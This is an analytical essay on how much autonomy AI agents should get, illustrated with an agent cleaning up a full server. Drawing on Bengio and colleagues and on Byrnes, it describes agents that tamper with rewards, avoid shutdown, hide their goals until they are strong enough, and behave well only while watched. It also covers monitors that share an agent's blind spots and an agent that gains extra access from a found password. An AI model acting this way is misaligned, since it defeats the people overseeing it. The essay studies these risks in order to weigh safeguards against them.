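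An agent can't answer for its actions, which is a good reason to decide who will before it starts work. That person doesn't necessarily have to approve every step, just as a haulage firm answers for its lorries without approving each turn. But somebody has to be able to stop an action in time if it could do damage that money can't repair.

### Giving up control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. They argue that people face more risk at each higher level because they have given up more control. This argument doesn't require a theory of judgement. The last column of this table applies their levels to the server.

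| Level | What the model determines | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The model summarises a disk report |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | It chooses between compressing logs and alerting someone |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | It picks a compression tool and a folder |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order, and when to stop | It lists, measures and compresses until it thinks there is enough room |
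| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own clean-up script and runs it |

Mitchell and colleagues then examine how more autonomy affects fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They draw on product marketing, industry surveys and news stories as well as research. They find that autonomy brings both opportunities and risks for five values (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), and they mark only rising risk for the other nine.

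Language models sometimes produce convincing falsehoods, and the risk from these errors grows with autonomy. In a system that makes a single tool call, an error can lead to the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, it carries over into later steps, and in a fully autonomous agent, nothing limits how far the outcome can drift from what people wanted. Security risk rises most sharply at the highest level of autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open a breach that its developers never considered.

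Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety. Several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one, and an agent might construct a process that gets around a guardrail. An agent that operates a computer the way a person does can also delete files or spend money without triggering any alarm. People may not be watching closely, because they tend to trust a system too much when it is usually right.

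Their main historical example is a nuclear false alarm. They write that in 1980 computers wrongly reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by checking one warning system against another. (The news article they cite is about a scare in 1979, so they may have confused two incidents, but this doesn't affect the argument.) An administrator who approves a deletion after reading only the agent's own summary has no second source of evidence. The example therefore supports control by people with independent information, which an approval button alone doesn't provide. The stakes also differ, because almost any delay is worthwhile to avoid nuclear war, but not to avoid a mistake in cleaning up temporary files.

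#### What counts as fully autonomous

Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two ways that don't quite match. On their scale, an agent is fully autonomous if it writes and runs new code. Elsewhere they describe a system that can do so "beyond predefined constraints", and they call a system semi-autonomous if people keep some control over it. Claude Code writes and runs new code, but by default it needs approval before it edits files or runs commands that change things, so it is fully autonomous by the first definition and semi-autonomous by the second. The paper's argument therefore applies to a kind of product that programmers now use every day if full autonomy has the first meaning, but only to agents that operate outside any human limits, which far fewer people would defend, if it has the second.

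*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, avoids this problem because it defines each level by the user's role. The server's administrator could have any of the following roles with the same model and tools.

- **Operator.** The administrator does the clean-up and asks the agent for help with particular commands.
- **Collaborator.** They share the work, and the administrator can take over any part of it.
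- **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the clean-up, but asks for advice, such as which projects have finished.
- **Approver.** The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that needs sign-off.
- **Observer.** The administrator can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

The essay treats autonomy as something developers choose, distinct from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background without supervision. Mitchell and colleagues' scale mostly measures what the essay calls agency. The distinction is useful in practice because a company worried about its backups can either limit the agent's agency by removing the delete command or limit its autonomy by requiring approval to use that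 command.

The essay also proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. A new tool or environment would require renewal. To find an agent's level, testers would run it without help and then add more human involvement in each round until it completed enough tasks. This test doesn't fit well with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability, since an agent that succeeds alone gets the highest level. It could also miss damage the agent does along the way. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space would pass even if it did so by deleting the only backups.

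#### Growing risk and excessive risk

An activity can become riskier and still be worth doing. Let $B(n)$ be the benefit of an agent at level $n$ of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and $R(n)$ the expected harm. To show that developers should stop at level 4, they need

$$R(5) - R(4) > B(5) - B(4).$$

Mitchell and colleagues give good reasons to think that the left side is positive, but they don't estimate the size of either side. They say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy. Yet they also say that agents become more helpful at each level of autonomy, and that greater autonomy may help agents solve environmental problems in ways people would not have foreseen. Some supporters of full autonomy hope that artificial general intelligence will help solve climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that any such system should also remain under some human control.

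This reply depends on people being able to keep control without losing most of the benefit. They probably can in a server clean-up, where waiting an hour for an answer does little harm. But as Chai and Railton point out, a driverless car sometimes has to avoid an accident in a fraction of a second, with no time to consult anybody. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but allows for exceptions. Some work may be so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. A closed environment, such as a sandbox, may also keep the agent's mistakes from affecting anything outside. That exception depends on the sandbox containing the agent, and in the statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

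The argument is stronger where the possible harm is so great that rough estimates are enough. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings wants to keep generative AI out of weapons and any other system that could injure or kill people until researchers can reliably predict when models will make things up. Cummings defines risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, so a robot vacuum cleaner can be quite erratic without much danger to anyone. At the other extreme, American forces in the 1991 Gulf War bombed an Iraqi plant labelled in English as a baby milk factory. The United States called the sign a ruse and the plant a biological weapons facility, which people still dispute. No rule would have settled the question, so Cummings thinks such decisions need a kind of expert judgement generative AI lacks.

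Much of Cummings's evidence about what models can't do, including a success rate of about 12% on planning tasks, comes from GPT-4 and is long out of date. But the condition for lifting the ban doesn't depend on those scores, because a model can plan well and still fail unpredictably. One of Cummings's own examples also shows a drawback of human control. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, delays in the remote link kept its human supervisors from intervening, and it was lost.

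### Good foresight and the wrong goal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system can understand the world very well while pursuing a goal that nobody wanted, and that better understanding then makes it more dangerous. Their worry is about agents that can predict what their actions will do, whereas many critics of autonomy doubt that agents can.

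In LeCun's planning procedure, the agent uses its world model $f$ to predict the result of each action and picks the one that scores best on $C$, which measures distance from the goal. If $C$ is wrong, improving $f$ makes the agent better at reaching the wrong result. Suppose $C$ rewards free disk space and penalises complaints from staff. An agent with a poor $f$ deletes the backups on Monday morning, and somebody notices at once. An agent with an excellent $f$ predicts the complaint and waits until just after the monthly backup check, because nobody will look again for several weeks.

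Bengio and colleagues describe several ways in which an agent could end up with the wrong goal.

- **Goal misspecification.** People write down a goal that leaves out part of what they meant. They compare this to drafting a law without loopholes.
- **Goal misgeneralisation.** The agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training and differs from it later. If every old file in training was disposable, an agent might learn to remove whatever looks old.
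- **Reward tampering.** The agent takes control of the mechanism that rewards it. One leading developer has seen a model attempt this, without success.

Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards wouldn't remove these problems. A health assistant rewarded for fitness tracker readings could learn to improve the readings instead of the user's health.

Bengio and colleagues also expect capable agents to develop some goals that nobody gave them. Almost any task is easier for an agent that is still running and has plenty of resources, so an agent may try to avoid shutdown just to finish its work. If it were weaker than the people around it, its best strategy would be to hide this goal and behave well until it was no longer weaker. This makes good outcomes a weaker test of whether to trust an agent's judgement. Years of good results would be reassuring about its foresight, but an agent waiting for an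 opportunity would produce the same results.

They don't estimate how likely this is, but they cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10%. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, people should evaluate the risk carefully before taking it. They say that losing control becomes both more likely and more severe as agents become more capable, which implies that today's agents pose less of this risk than their successors will. The argument is therefore a weak reason to stop a present-day agent from compressing logs, but a much better reason not to grant agents more autonomy just because their predictions have improved.

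#### A system that explains instead of acting

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain its observations, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It has no goal to achieve in the world. It would try to explain why people write what they do, whereas a language model imitates their writing. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to help scientists with their research, check the actions that agents propose, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

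The checking role works by averaging over theories. If $D$ is the evidence, $\theta$ is a theory that might explain it, and $a$ is an action that an agent has proposed, then in the usual notation of Bayesian statistics

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_\theta P(\text{harm} \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D).$$

Suppose that, given the folder names and the company's documents, there is a 90% chance that another copy of the backups exists and a 10% chance that these are the only ones. Deleting them does harm only in the second case, so the probability of harm is 10%. If the company tolerates only a 1% risk of harm, the guardrail blocks the command, whereas an agent that acted on the most likely theory would have deleted the files.

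Bengio and colleagues take several precautions to keep Scientist AI from turning into an agent. Its training objective doesn't depend on the effects of its interactions with the world, so it can't earn a better score by influencing events. Users can also ask it to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. Otherwise, an election forecast could affect the result and make itself come true. They add that the training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to the correct probabilities. They contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

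Scientist AI has no goals of its own, but people could still turn it into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A user could ask what to do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Developers have already used this loop to turn language models into agents. Bengio and colleagues call for technical guardrails, security around the system, and laws in response.

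It is also unclear how much such a system could learn. Chai and Railton argue that every action tests an expectation, which makes acting one of the main ways to learn. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI could design experiments without carrying them out. It could then learn from the results when people run them. That seems right in principle, but laboratories run experiments far more slowly than AlphaZero played games.

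Companies may not want a system that only answers questions, since someone else then has to act on the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the commercial and military pressure to build agents. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on restrictions if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits. They propose the guardrail partly in case countries don't agree and companies build powerful agents anyway.

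A more basic problem is that the guardrail also has to predict consequences. Suppose the company's auditors use the old backups every spring, but nothing in the evidence suggests this. If none of the guardrail's theories includes the auditors, it will underestimate the harm of deleting the files, no matter how faithfully it reports its uncertainty. The company could lower the threshold from 1% to 0.1% to allow for such omissions, but the guardrail would then also block many harmless deletions.

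## The case that tool feedback and monitoring can supply the check

A good administrator can clean up an unfamiliar server by looking before each step, checking the result afterwards, and keeping a copy of anything they might want back. People who favour more autonomy believe an agent can work similarly. They think tool feedback lets the agent correct most of its mistakes, and that people, monitors and backups can deal with the ones it doesn't notice. Their case therefore doesn't require the model to foresee every consequence of a command.

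### Acting in order to find out

The feedback argument usually starts from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. A model that only reasons relies on its memory, so an early false "fact" can spoil everything after it. If it only acts, it receives the results of its commands but never works out in words what they mean for the plan.

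At step $t$ the agent has a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which is the record of everything it has observed ($o$) and done ($a$) so far. Its policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. ReAct enlarges the set of available actions $\mathcal{A}$ by adding $\mathcal{L}$, the set of all possible pieces of text, so the agent chooses from $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. Choosing a piece of text means writing down a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and so influences later choices.

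On the server with the full disk, the agent might first think that last year's backups are probably spare copies. It then lists the folder and sees that another program read those files this morning. With that information in its context, the model becomes more likely to think "something still uses these" and check the logs than to delete the files. It recovers from its wrong first guess without any change to its parameters.

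Yao and colleagues illustrate the value of the thoughts with a text game in which an agent has to find a pepper shaker. An agent that only acted didn't register that the shaker wasn't in a particular sink, and kept issuing commands that made no sense. The researchers also gave a model three commands for searching Wikipedia and had it answer questions that required facts from several articles. They then read 50 failed attempts by each method. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of the model that only reasoned, and none of ReAct's. But in 23% of ReAct's failures a search returned nothing useful, and in 47% the model reasoned badly, sometimes by repeating the same thought and action.

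The model was PaLM, which is now very old, so the percentages don't describe current agents. The pattern still makes sense, because feedback corrects the beliefs that an agent checks against a source with the relevant information. For example, a folder listing can show that a program used a file this morning, but not that the auditors will want it in April.

There is also some doubt about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, made performance worse, and alternating thoughts with actions didn't explain the gains. If that is right, ReAct is weak evidence that writing out thoughts makes a model a better planner. The finding is less of a problem for the argument about feedback,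 which only needs the model to respond sensibly to what its tools return. Developers also now train models to do this, so they no longer depend on a few examples in a prompt.

### Building the correction into the model

The simplest way to train a model to use tools is to have it imitate records of successful tool use. *VerlTool* (2025), a system for training tool-using agents, treats this as static guidance. The model learns what a correct call looks like but doesn't practice recovering from its own incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model makes a call, reads any error message and tries again.

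The reward usually comes from an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it was a small final stage of that project, with about 10,000 prompts, which people now see as a precursor to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Researchers have since extended the idea from single answers to whole sequences of actions. In the notation of *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), slightly adapted, training tries to maximise

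$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, E)}\big[R(\tau)\big], \qquad \tau = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{T-1}, o_{T-1}, a_T).$$

- $x$ is a task, such as a bug to fix, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of tasks it comes from.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they produce.
- $E$ is the environment of tools, which returns an observation $o_t$ after each action $a_t$ except the last.
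- $\tau$ is one complete attempt, with $T$ actions in it.
- $R(\tau)$ is the reward for that attempt, for example 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so $J(\theta)$ is the average reward over many tasks and many attempts.

The term $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ matters for this debate because it means that the model generates the attempts itself. In pre-training the model learns from what people wrote, whereas here it learns from its own actions, including its mistakes and what its tools returned after them. It has therefore encountered, and sometimes recovered from, the unfamiliar situations in which a model trained only to imitate would accumulate errors.

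Training on human ratings can't supply this check. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes preference training as a decision process with a single step ($T = 1$). The model answers and receives a score, and the episode ends before any consequence of the answer could appear.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes how a single reward at the end changes the model. The developer runs the model $K$ times on the same task and compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

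$$A^{(k)} = \frac{r^{(k)} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $r^{(k)}$ is the reward for attempt $k$, std is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the others. If the two successes came from reading an error message carefully and revising the fix, the model will do more of that in future. Nobody has to write a rule telling it to. (If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.)

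This is a serious answer to the claim that nothing has tested a model's judgement. But the reward usually comes only at the end of an attempt, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, and every step then gets the same credit. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that such a reward can't separate useful actions from redundant or mistaken ones. If one of the two successful attempts also deleted a folder unnecessarily, the deletion gets +1.7 too. Researchers are working on rewards for individual steps, and *Lean4AgenticRL* derives them from a formal language that a program can check.

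*BRIDGE* (2026) averages the training objective over only the text the model writes, leaving out the text its tools return. This bears on Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn from surprise, because the model gets credit for acting well after an error message but not for having predicted the message. This kind of training therefore supplies the goal Sutton said was missing, but not the transition model that learns from everything the agent observes. A supporter of autonomy can reasonably reply that reacting well is often enough. That reply fails when the agent's first action destroys what it was supposed to protect, because it is then too late to react.

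The method also needs a check that a program can run, and *CM2* (2026) says that realistic goals for agents often don't have one. It replaces the single check with a checklist and trains the agent with tools that a language model simulates. This makes it much cheaper to train on open-ended tasks. However, the "consequences" in that training are another language model's account of what the tools would have returned, so this brings back much of the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to remove.

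### Three safety claims for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents act on their own for months or years, and that agents may become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking. But they claim three benefits for safety.

A fixed system may not notice that its surroundings have changed. Silver and Sutton give the examples of a hardware failure, a pandemic and a new scientific discovery. An agent that learns from experience could notice such changes and adjust. It could also notice that its behaviour was causing people concern or distress, and behave differently. An agent that upset the staff with its first clean-up of the server would be more careful with the second. Today's agents mostly adapt in this way only within a single task.

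Silver and Sutton argue that people can often repair a poorly chosen reward by trial and error. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. If the reward function responds to signs of human concern, it can change long before the machine has used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set each other targets and revise them when somebody games them. They add that, as with people, perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

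Silver and Sutton think the time it takes to gain experience in the physical world may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. For example, a drug designed with AI still needs lengthy trials. This limit is weakest for software agents, because a test suite runs in seconds. The claim is also about the overall pace of AI progress, and a slower pace would not stop a company's agent from deleting a folder in less than a second.

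The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on reinforcement-learning agents, disputes in a long reply to the paper. Byrnes agrees that agents trained on experience could become extremely capable, but he argues that a reward can come straight from the real world and still teach the wrong goal. If the reward depends on a user's heart rate and step count, a powerful enough agent might do best by forcing the user to exercise all day. Adding a penalty for signs of distress gives the agent a reason to suppress those signs, even if the user is still distressed.

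Silver and Sutton's two-level arrangement, in which the user's feedback adjusts the reward function, doesn't satisfy Byrnes either. The feedback selects from a range of possible reward functions that combine signals such as weight, profit or exam results. If all of these functions would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible, selecting among them better won't help. Rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for.

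Byrnes accepts that trial and error works well now. Developers run an agent, see it misbehave, change the reward or the training environment, and run it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and then fail suddenly, when agents can plan well enough to treat correction by their programmers as one more obstacle. Such an agent would behave well while anyone was watching, so the developers would see no errors to learn from.

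This is mostly an objection to future systems. In 2025 Byrnes thought that language models still got most of their behaviour from human text, so a model that seemed nice probably was, with some caveats. For the agent on the server, trial and error works well as a way for a developer to discover that "free up some space" leads to deleted backups and to train the habit away, but some company loses its backups in the process. Byrnes makes a related concession in the discussion below the reply, that an agent that keeps learning rarely stays in unfamiliar territory for long because its new experiences update it, though irreversible actions are an exception.

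### Safeguards outside the model

Supporters of autonomy can accept that feedback comes too late for some mistakes and add a safeguard between the model and the server to handle those. Salman and colleagues think a harness can partly make up for the model's weaknesses, but they also note that each addition takes time and can itself fail.

#### Approval before risky steps

The most familiar safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Asking about everything is tedious, so the hard part is deciding when it should ask. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose three situations in which an agent should pause, each calling for a different response.

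| What is missing | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the tool requires | Someone writes "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much | Ask for those particular details |
| Confirmation of something the action depends on | The agent assumes that another copy of the backups exists | Run one limited check, then hand over to a person if that doesn't settle it |
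| Authority for a major step | Nobody has approved deleting this folder | State the consequences and ask for explicit approval |

They want a policy attached to particular tools, rather than the model's reading of the request, to determine which steps count as major. This is sensible because the critics' complaint is that the model may not recognise a serious step. A rule that pauses every delete command on the backup volume works whether or not the model understands backups. Each pause also leaves a record of what the agent didn't know.

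The rule still depends on somebody having thought of the backup volume. It also depends on the administrator checking each request, and one who gets forty in a morning may well approve the next one without opening the folder.

#### Automated blocking

A program can also inspect each tool call and refuse some without asking anyone. The simplest version is a list of forbidden commands. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a more refined system, FIDES, which labels data by how far it can be trusted. If text from an unknown web page is about to influence a powerful command, FIDES blocks the command. This protects against attackers who hide instructions in pages the agent reads.

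Fixed rules are predictable, but they cover only the situations their writers anticipated. A company can also have a second language model read the proposed action, and perhaps the agent's chain of thought, and judge whether to allow it. This monitor may catch a danger that no rule covers. Its job is easier than the agent's in one respect, because it only has to find faults in a plan, not come up with one. It also isn't responsible for finishing the task, so it lacks the tendency to press on that training may have given the agent.

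A monitor that blocks too many harmless commands makes the agent useless, and its users will probably look for a way to turn the monitor off.

#### Restricted permissions

Permissions are simpler and in some ways better, because they don't require anyone to judge an individual action correctly. If the agent's account can read the backup volume but can't write to it, the agent can't delete the backups, even if it and its monitor both misjudge the action. The company could allow the agent only to compress logs and empty one temporary folder.

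Withholding a permission prevents an agent from misusing it, but the agent may need that permission to do its job. If the only way to free enough space is to delete old backups, someone must have permission to delete them. Restrictions therefore suit narrow, repetitive jobs much better than the open-ended ones people most want agents to do. Restrictions can also fail in practice, since an agent that finds a colleague's password in a script may gain more access than its owner intended.

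#### Backups and dry runs

A company can limit the harm from a mistake instead of preventing it. A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. For the clean-up, it might list 412 files and their total size. In LeCun's terms, the software that would carry out the command gives the agent a nearly perfect world model of that single command. But this model covers only the command's immediate effect. The dry run can list the files correctly without showing that they are the last copies.

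Backups and delayed deletion cover some of what a dry run misses. The harness could take a snapshot of the disk before the agent begins, or turn every delete command into a move to a holding folder that empties after 90 days. An action that was irreversible then becomes reversible for 90 days, which gives slow feedback time to arrive. If someone complains in week six, the administrator moves the files back. (On a full disk this obviously requires somewhere else to put them.)

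Backups and folders that hold deleted files are probably the best reply to the worry about irreversible actions, but they have fairly clear limits. Nobody can recall a leaked customer list, and a company may not recover a payment to a fraudster. A backup gives little protection if the agent also has permission to delete it. If a folder holds deleted files for only 90 days, a yearly audit will usually come too late to restore them.

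#### Autonomy that grows with the record

Employers rarely give a new administrator full access on the first day, and a company can treat an agent the same way. At first a person approves every action. After enough good results with one kind of action, such as emptying temporary folders, the company drops the approval requirement for that kind and keeps it for the rest. If something goes wrong, the company restores the requirement.

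This proposal is attractive because it is consistent with much of the critics' premise. An agent's judgement would still be tested against outcomes before anyone relied on it, and the test would happen under supervision. The proposal also addresses the worry that an agent never allowed to act will never gain experience.

The length of the test depends on the failure rate the company can tolerate. A standard rule of thumb is that after $n$ trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. So 300 harmless deletions support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that fewer than one deletion in 10,000 does harm, the company would need around 30,000 harmless deletions, and it would have to know that they were harmless, which is difficult if the harm takes months to appear. The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier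 ones, so a spotless record with temporary folders is poor evidence about databases. And no record would expose the patient, deceptive agent that Bengio and colleagues worry about.

People already extend trust this way informally. Anthropic's figures showed that experienced Claude Code users switch to full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. They may have learned which tasks the agent handles well, or they may just be tired of approving each action.

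### How much shared blind spots cost

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 2% of them would do harm, which makes 20. A monitor that stops 90% of harmful actions catches 18 and lets 2 through. If people can undo half of the damage, 1 irreversible harm remains. In general, with $N$ actions, a harmful share $h$, a share $s$ that the monitor stops and a share $u$ that people can undo, the expected number of irreversible harms is

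$$N \cdot h \cdot (1-s) \cdot (1-u).$$

The numbers are invented, but a 90% catch rate is plausible, since Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions in their own preliminary trial.

But a monitor's catch rate depends on which agent's mistakes it is checking. An agent and a monitor that learned from much the same text may both classify year-old backups as safe to delete. The monitor would then catch random slips well but often miss the errors this agent tends to make. If it stops only 50% of the harmful actions, 10 get through and 5 are irreversible, five times as many as before.

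| Monitor stops | People can undo | Harmful actions that get through | Irreversible harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 90% | 10 | 1 |

The last row combines the worse monitor with better backups, and irreversible harms fall back to 1. Backups can limit the damage from a mistake even when nobody has recognised it, so a belief that the agent and monitor share can't weaken them in the same way. This is a good reason to spend money on recovery before spending it on a better monitor.

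Adding a second monitor helps only if it stops some of the harmful actions the first one misses. If two monitors each stop 90% and their errors are independent, only 1% of the harmful actions get past both, or 0.2 in this example. If they miss the same actions, 2 still get through. A company therefore gains more from checks that fail in different ways, such as a fixed rule about the backup volume combined with a person who looks at the disk itself.

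The calculation weights every harm equally, so it overstates how well the safeguards work if the rare mistakes they miss are also the worst. Losing one customer database, for example, can easily matter more than misplacing nineteen log files.

### Institutions and the pace of change

All these safeguards exist, but a company has to choose them, pay for them and keep them switched on. Whether enough companies will do so before agents take over more dangerous work depends partly on institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are fairly optimistic about this, on certain conditions. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast it transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology improves.

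Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics have correctly identified the bottleneck but should also ask how to reform drug testing so that it is faster and still works. The same question applies to agents. If a company can't safely let an agent tidy its server because the company has never tested its backups, a restore test might remove that bottleneck, but a better model won't.

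In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already described a future in which people and organisations stay in control of advanced AI, and controlling it takes up a growing share of people's work. On this view, an administrator who supervises ten agents would still have that job after the agents improve. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people can keep control this way without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

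Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Making models safe is only one of the defences they want. In the calculation above, resilience corresponds roughly to raising $u$, the share of the damage that people can undo. Kapoor and colleagues are also impatient with critics who want to protect current arrangements for their own sake, and give the resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They think slowing things down can gain valuable time but isn't a goal in itself.

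This position is most convincing for work that already has strong institutions around it. A hospital has regulators, insurers and professional bodies, so no employee can quickly hand its prescribing over to an agent on their own. The position is less convincing for software, where a programmer can go from approving every command to approving none by changing one setting, and their employer may not find out until something breaks. Unless the organisation controls permissions centrally, its least patient users set the pace of adoption.

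Kapoor and colleagues also describe a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. In their first open-ended tests of AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. This gap is roughly what one would expect if training on verifiable rewards works where a program can check the result but transfers poorly to other tasks. Companies therefore have a reason to give agents autonomy first on jobs whose results they can check, even when the same agent seems equally confident about other jobs.

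## Whether agents can predict the results of their actions

Before an agent runs a command, it can write down what it expects to see afterwards. The software then returns the real output, and researchers can compare the two. In this task, called next-observation prediction, a model $f_\theta$ receives the system prompt $c$, everything the agent has observed ($o$) and done ($a$) so far, and the action it now proposes. It has to produce

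$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}),$$

which researchers score against the real next observation $o_{t+1}$.

This makes part of the dispute measurable, including LeCun's claim that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions at all. But the next observation is only what the agent reads back, which can leave out much of what the action did. On a Linux server, a successful delete command normally prints nothing, so a model that predicts no output is correct even if it doesn't foresee that the command will erase the company's last backups.

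### How errors add up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets $n$ steps in a row right is $p^n$. With 95% accuracy per step, the chance of a correct 20-step prediction is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Even at 99% per step it is only about 82%, and a 90% chance would require about 99.5% accuracy per step.

Real errors may not be independent, so accuracy over a whole sequence can be higher or lower than this estimate. If all of a model's mistakes fall in 5% of 20-step tasks, it predicts every step correctly in the other 95%. But one wrong assumption early on can also make many later predictions fail.

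An agent rarely has to predict 20 steps in advance, because it reads the real output after each one. It still gets about one prediction in 20 wrong, but it sees the error before taking the next step, so the 36% figure is a poor guide to how often agents succeed at 20-step tasks.

An agent can't undo an irreversible action after observing its result, so the accuracy of a single prediction can matter more for these actions than accuracy over a long sequence.

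### Direct tests

The broadest test so far comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers ran agents on existing benchmarks and recorded every action and real response. They then gave other models the history up to some point and asked them to predict what came next. The resulting test has 2,170 samples from seven kinds of environment.

A judge model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Predictions had to match exactly only where the history determined the answer, such as the contents of a file the agent had just written. For a timestamp or process number, any plausible value was acceptable.

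| Environment | What the model predicts | Best score (of 100) | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | The next state of the windows | 70.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| External tools | The reply from a database or app | 70.1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Software engineering | File contents, test output, errors | 68.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld |
| Android | The next screen | 61.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Terminal | The output of a command | 59.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
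| Web browser | The next page | 54.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web search | The search results | 37.8 | Qwen-AgentWorld |

The best overall score was 58.7, from a model the team trained specifically for this task. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 58.3. These scores are average marks for quality, not percentages of correct predictions. Developers have released stronger models since.

The low score for web search is the least worrying, because no one can know search results in advance and an agent that guesses them wrongly has done no harm. A separate set of tests, scored mostly by fixed rules, is more relevant to the server. When a terminal command was bound to fail, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted an error 88.7% of the time. But when the right answer depended on something an earlier command had changed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 56.1%. Models seem to know fairly well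 what commands do, but seem worse at keeping track of what they have already done to a particular machine.

The team also looked at predictions that an agent makes unprompted while it reasons. On a set of terminal tasks, a mid-sized Qwen model's explicit predictions matched the real output 69.9% of the time, rising to 78.3% after training on next-observation prediction. In one task, the agent had to route messages to a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting them. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the routing settings would be enough, and it tried variations on this until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the routing settings, so it fixed the list of recipients instead.

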